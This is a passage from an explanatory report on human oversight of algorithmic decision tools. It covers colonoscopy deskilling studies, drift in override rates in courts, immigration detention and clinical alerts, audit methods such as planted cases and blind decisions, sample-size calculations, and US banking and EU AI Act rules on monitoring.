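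The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, as it did. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for this, partly because they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

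The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two thirds of the overall decline. Their earlier rate was unusually high, so some of the drop could be a return to normal after a lucky few months. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is reassuring, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

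If the effect is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly when it is off.

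In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be reallocating their skill, spending less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. But nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had redirected their attention, and a patient examined without AI still depends on the doctor's own search. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

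### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested for skill loss among 13 doctors at three clinics in Norway. The doctors examined patients before they had AI, then with it, then after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the study measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Polyps include adenomas and some harmless growths. Mori worked on both this study and the previous one.

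| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 doctors with 100–1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 doctors with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Over half of that gain remained in the group's detection rate in the last phase, but mostly because the mix of doctors doing the examinations had changed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, and all three had below-average detection rates to begin with. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8%. Individually, three doctors did worse than before AI, two did better and two did about the same, but these changes largely cancelled out.

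The experienced doctors showed no clear decline, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a fall of about five points, so it doesn't firmly contradict the Polish result. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that they hadn't come to depend on it. The study ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline in finding them.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the problem is relaxed attention, it may go away soon after doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring for doctors who give up AI than for those who use it on most days and occasionally have to work without it.

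*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al (2026)* summarises a longer study, which followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years while AI was available in half of the examination rooms. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Ordinary practice over three years could have improved doctors' skills enough to hide a loss caused by AI. Still, neither this study nor the Norwegian one found a drop like the one in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence of lost skill.

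### Staff who never learn to work unaided

An organisation can lose skills as experienced doctors retire, even if those doctors keep their own skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. Its priority for future research is how training with AI affects later unaided performance. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until somebody takes the AI away.

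The Norwegian results offer limited reassurance. As a group, the less experienced doctors were no worse after using AI, but their first-phase and last-phase examinations were on average about 17 months apart. Trainees might normally improve in that time, so the lack of change could mean that AI had slowed their learning. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors had already done more than that.

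Chances to practise without AI may become rare. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 doctors at American veterans' hospitals. About three quarters used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

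We can't estimate from the colonoscopy figures how much skill a judge or social worker would lose, because scanning a video for small growths is very different from weighing a criminal record or a family's history. But an agency could run a similar check by hiding the score in a random sample of cases until staff had recorded their own decision. Staff would get practice at judging unaided, and the agency could compare newcomers with veterans on cases that neither group had chosen. The check would be most informative if it began while the agency still employed people who had worked without the tool.

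## What an early override rate predicts

Agencies tend to evaluate a risk tool in its first year, while managers and funders are still asking whether it works. An early override rate can predict how often staff will override the tool later without predicting whether those overrides will still correct its mistakes, though an agency may assume it predicts both. If staff override 20% of recommendations in the first six months, they may still override about 20% in year five but correct far fewer of the tool's mistakes.

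### Early and late readings compared

The table pairs an early reading with a later one for the main cases.

| Case and measure | Early reading | Later reading | Did the tool change in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail: defendants granted non-financial release | 34% just after the June 2011 law | Below 27.5% in January 2016 | Yes, replaced in July 2013 |
| New York City bail: recommended releases granted, violent felonies | 44% in early 2020 | 30% in 2023 | No, but the bail law did |
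| Virginia sentencing: extra sentence length just above the cutoff | About 23% in fiscal years 2003–04 | Mostly indistinguishable from zero | Yes, new cutoff in July 2004 |
| ICE detention: supervisors' override rate | 21.9% in 2012–13 | 7.6% in early to mid-2014 | Yes, to match staff decisions |
| Clinical trial alerts: doctors' response rate | About 50% at launch | About 35% after 36 weeks | No change reported |
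| Boston allergy alerts: override rate | 83.3% in 2004 | 87.6% in 2013 | Small additions to the rules |
| Seoul drug alerts: average doctor's override rate | First 12 months | 4.9 points higher in the next six | No major change known |
| Sanford painkiller alert: override rate | 40% in 2020 | 40% in 2024 | No change reported |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The Boston series began long after the hospitals introduced their alerts, so it can show ordinary drift but not how any effect of the launch wore off.

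Agreement with the tool rose only in the ICE row, where the agency had rewritten the recommendations. In the other rows it fell or stayed level. We can't conclude from these cases that agreement usually declines, because researchers are less likely to study and publish a rate that stays level.

The simplest forecast is that the later rate will equal the early one. This would have been exactly right at Sanford and wrong by about four points over nine years in Boston. In New York, a forecast based on the first months of 2020 would have been wrong by 14 points, but one based on 2021, when 31% of these defendants got the recommended release, would have been wrong by only one. Waiting a year helped there, probably because the first reading came just before the pandemic and in the middle of a bail reform. It wouldn't have helped in Seoul, where the override rate began to rise at about month 12.

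An early measurement can also predict the lasting change in one outcome but not in another. In Kentucky, part of the early rise in non-financial release may have lasted until 2016, but the early rise in actual releases eventually disappeared.

### When the short run is a good guide

Online companies face the same forecasting problem with far more data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms test a change by showing it to randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else. Most tests last between three days and three months, but the companies care about effects over the following quarters.

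The simplest way to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users in six months is to measure how it affects that number this week. The experts call this early measurement an "autosurrogate", and they agreed that more elaborate predictions often fail to beat it. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

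However, the experts mostly judged these forecasts by whether the early and late results led to the same decision. A forecast can pass that test and still be far off about the size of an effect. When Pinterest added badges to its app, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but stayed positive. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

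Participants also reported that a change to how social media posts are ranked can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily use. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

A risk tool's early override rate should be a good guide to later rates if the conditions that produced it persist. Sanford's alert, for example, was rare and specific when it began and remained so. The early rate is a poor guide if it depends on training sessions, publicity or close supervision, since these usually lapse. One platform discards the first few days of data from every test to avoid such novelty effects. A court would have to discard months of data, because a judge sees far fewer recommendations in a week than an app user does.

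Participants also listed situations in which an outcome's early value can be a poor predictor, including the launch of a new product or a radical change to an old one. An agency adopting its first risk tool is in much the same position.

Projecting the early decline forward is an unreliable way to allow for a launch effect, because a small measurement error can change the forecast substantially. Suppose a tool's influence is 30% in its first year, 22% in its second and 18% in its third. The drop has halved from eight points to four, and if it keeps halving every year, influence will settle at 14%. But with a third reading of 17%, the same method would give about 9%, and with 19%, about 17%. Few agencies could measure influence precisely enough to rule out an error of one point.

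One participant said a good early measure can stop working once a company tries to improve it. For example, a platform might find that people who are active after seven days are often still active after 60, and start sending everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise, but activity on day 60 wouldn't rise as much. ICE did something similar when it edited its tool partly to reduce overrides, so a low override rate no longer meant the same thing.

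### Why officials differ from app users

The platforms were forecasting the effect of a change, measured against a control group. An override rate is a level, with no control group to compare it with. A holiday that keeps people off an app affects both groups in the experiment and largely cancels out, but a year with more violent arrests directly changes a court's override rate. The tool's influence, θ, and the jump at a cutoff are more comparable to a platform's result, but few agencies measure either.

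An agency's officials also differ from a platform's users. A platform has millions of users, who make decisions for themselves and can leave if they are bored. An agency may have 30 officials, who make decisions about other people, have to open the tool, and answer to supervisors or voters. A new chief judge or a union's endorsement can shift many of these officials' decisions at once. Most of these companies treat six months or a year as the long run, but a court may keep a tool for a decade.

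Even the platforms' evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of tests they run. Sigerson and colleagues found little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. They note that teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large, so the tests that run for months are not typical.

### Two meanings of a 5% override rate

Even a perfect forecast of the override rate would leave open whether the overrides catch errors. Two agencies could both have a rate of 5%:

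| Per 1,000 decisions | Accurate tool, attentive reviewers | Inaccurate tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 42 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 | 8 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Mistakes left after review | 20 | 166 |

The two agencies have the same override rate, but the first agency's reviewers catch 80% of the tool's errors and the second's catch 21%. An agency's override rate could stay at 5% for five years while its reviewers slowly went from the first catch rate to the second, if the tool became less accurate as they became less careful.

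A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because it can include both helpful and harmful overrides. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and lowered profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little past data on them.

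An agency can separate the two columns of the table if it knows how often reviewers override wrong recommendations (c) and correct ones (f). The tool's error rate is then:

error rate = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

If f is 1%, the first agency's error rate is (5 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 5%, and the second's is (5 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 20%. But c and f are difficult to measure.

### Checks that show whether overrides catch errors

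An agency can plant cases with known errors in the ordinary workload and count how many of them reviewers override. A probation department might take a closed file and delete two earlier convictions from the tool's input, but leave them in the papers the officer reads. Someone has to intercept the decision before it affects a real person. The agency should also plant some correct recommendations that look odd at first, or reviewers who override everything unusual would score well.

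Anthropic's test with one dangerous command among ordinary requests was a check of this kind, and it revealed a refusal rate that usage records could not have shown. Planted cases are harder to use in court, since a judge can't hold a hearing for an invented defendant. They also measure only the errors somebody thought to plant, and a missing conviction is easier to notice than a score slightly too high for everyone from one neighbourhood. Staff who know about the tests will probably pay closer attention, including to real cases, as long as they can't tell which cases are planted.

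A second official can decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. The share of these blind decisions that match the recommendation is an estimate of B, the agreement that would occur without the tool. If adherence is 95% and B is 94%, then θ is (95 − 94) / (100 − 94), or about 17%, and the tool changes little. If B is 70%, θ is about 83%, and officials defer to the tool in most cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

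This comparison shows influence but not whether the tool or the reviewer was right. To learn that, the agency could ask a panel of experienced staff to judge a sample of cases without knowing what the tool recommended or what the reviewer decided. The sample has to include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because any error the reviewer missed is among the accepted cases. Most agencies that do audits audit the overrides, since those come with a written reason.

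An agency can also turn the tool off for randomly chosen days or weeks. This gives it a new baseline every year, whereas Kentucky's researchers had to project one forward from before 2011. The platform experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment and that even a few are valuable. If judges have to consider the score in every case, as in Kentucky, the law may need to change first. Performance on days without the tool can also be misleading, because people who usually have it may relax when it is off, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done.

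The cheapest measure is a better log. Each entry should identify the official, the version of the tool, the recommendation, the default and the final decision. The agency could then follow the same people over time, and either compare override rates only within a version or rerun the old version on new cases. Attaching names is risky, however, because staff will aim for whichever rate managers want if managers begin to treat a low override rate as good performance or a high one as proof of diligence.

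### How many decisions a comparison needs

Small changes in a low override rate are hard to detect. To compare two periods, an agency needs roughly this many decisions in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rate hasn't changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 5% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 1,500 decisions per period. The agency would expect 75 overrides in the first period and 45 in the second. With only 500 decisions per period, it would miss the same fall nearly two-thirds of the time.

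Many agencies are too small for this. The juvenile intake centre in Sedgwick County made 623 assessments in 2021 in which an override was possible. At that volume it would need well over two years to collect each sample, by which time the staff, the cases and perhaps the tool would have changed.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, which is false if some reviewers override much more than others. Suppose each reviewer makes 150 decisions per period, and their true override rates vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the agency had entirely different reviewers in each period, it would need about 4.5 times as many decisions and reviewers as the formula gives. Following the same reviewers in both periods avoids most of this problem, because their lasting differences cancel out.

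An agency can use a much smaller sample with planted cases because every one contains an error. It needs about 80 planted errors per period to detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share caught. That is a large drop, but an agency would want to know about it, and it might never show up in the override rate.

### How a drift in adherence changes results

In the simplest case, a fall in adherence reduces accuracy in proportion to how much more accurate the tool is than its users. If a tool is right 95% of the time and staff alone are right 85% of the time, staff who follow the tool with probability θ = 0.9, whether or not it is right, will be right 94% of the time. If θ falls to 0.6, they will be right 91% of the time.

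The effect can be much larger when one recommendation depends on another. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence-aware model, from which θ comes, a person makes a series of decisions and follows the advice each time with probability θ. The paper's example could describe a tool that advises a doctor to start a new treatment and then to take a follow-up step. If the doctor ignores the first recommendation, the patient gets the usual care, which works well. But a doctor who follows only the first returns to old habits that harm a patient on the new treatment.

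With the paper's numbers, usual care is worth 0.50, the complete new treatment 0.55, and the new treatment with the wrong follow-up −0.45. The average result is

θ² × 0.55 + θ(1 − θ) × (−0.45) + (1 − θ) × 0.50

| θ | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.455 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0 (usual care) | 0.50 |

A trial with perfect adherence would find that the tool improves results by 10%. If adherence later fell to 90%, results would be 9% worse than if the hospital had never bought the tool, even though that rate would look excellent on a monitoring report. The hospital would do better to recommend usual care if adherence were below 95%.

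A drift away from the tool can also improve results. In the paper's second version of the example, the doctor's own follow-up is better than the one the tool recommends. The average result is 0.55 with full adherence, about 0.64 at θ = 0.90 and about 0.78 at θ = 0.50. So the direction of a drift doesn't show whether results are improving or worsening.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that designers should choose recommendations to suit the adherence they will get. The best recommendations stay the same over a range of θ and then change at a threshold, so a modest drift in θ may make no difference or may mean that the current recommendations are no longer the best. A designer who relies on θ from the first few months could therefore choose recommendations that no longer suit the staff in year five. ICE also edited its tool to suit how staff behaved, but its goal was agreement, whereas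 this method is designed to improve results, even if that may mean more overrides.

### What regulators require over time

Lenders have monitored overrides for longer than most public agencies have. A loan officer overrides a credit score by approving an applicant below the bank's cutoff or refusing one above it. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Credit Scoring Models*, guidance that required managers to revalidate their models regularly and review reports on "the performance of overrides". OCC examiners had found banks with excessive overrides and staff who lacked the training to monitor the models.

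How overrides turn out is more informative than how often they happen. A bank that approves someone against the score will find out whether they repay, so it can compare those loans with others. It can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Override rates are also hard to compare between banks, since each bank sets its own cutoff based on how much risk it will accept, as the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) explains.

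On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing model risk and withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring bulletin and its appendix (OCC, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which OCC describes as new and rapidly evolving.

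The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in justice, policing, migration and public services. *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

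*Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. In principle that includes the rules on oversight, so a provider might have to check whether reviewers still catch errors in year five. But none of the three articles sets an acceptable override rate or requires planted cases or blind decisions. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could fill part of this gap. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data with providers, so monitoring of their tools may remain limited.

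The minimum period for keeping logs is also too short for the comparisons described here. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months can't compare the first year with the fifth, and a small one may not make 1,500 decisions in that time. Other laws may require organisations to keep logs for longer or limit how long they can keep them, especially where the logs contain personal data.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26:

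| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as those in justice and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Article 72's duties will probably begin on the same dates as the postponed sections. The amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 72 covers only those systems. A court or immigration office that already uses a high-risk system may have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design after the new rules begin to apply.

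The delay happened partly because technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. For now, agencies that want to know whether their reviewers still catch errors will have to design their own checks. Those that start checking before launch will have a baseline that agencies starting later can't recover.
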